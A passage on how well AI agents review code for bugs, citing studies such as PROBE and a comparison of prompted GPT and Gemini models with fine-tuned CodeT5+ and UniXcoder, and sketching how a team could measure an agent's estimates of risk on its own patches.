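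When agents review other code, the share of bugs they find depends heavily on the task. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of bugs, counting only those among its top five findings on each pull request. Agents did worse on large industry repositories, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed code. *PROBE* (2026) had agents search whole repositories for bugs that maintainers later fixed. The best set-up found 20.8% of these bugs, and at most 8.1% of any set-up's reports matched one. Many of the other reports described real bugs that maintainers hadn't fixed, so the false-alarm rate can't be calculated from the share that matched.

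Asking a language model for a verdict may also work less well than training a predictor. Monteiro and colleagues cite their earlier comparison on human commits, in which fine-tuned CodeT5+ and UniXcoder clearly outperformed GPT and Gemini models that received only a prompt. Those GPT and Gemini models are older than the ones in Foresight-SWE, so the gap may have changed.

A team could measure how well an agent reviews its own work by freezing each patch, recording the agent's estimate of the risk, and only then running the hidden tests. It would also have to examine warnings on patches that pass, since these may contain a bug the tests miss. When a vendor changes the model, the team could use the same set of past tasks to compare the old and new models on known defects without waiting three months for labels. This wouldn't give the new model's bug rate on everyday work. Nobody appears to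 have tested either use in a defect predictor.
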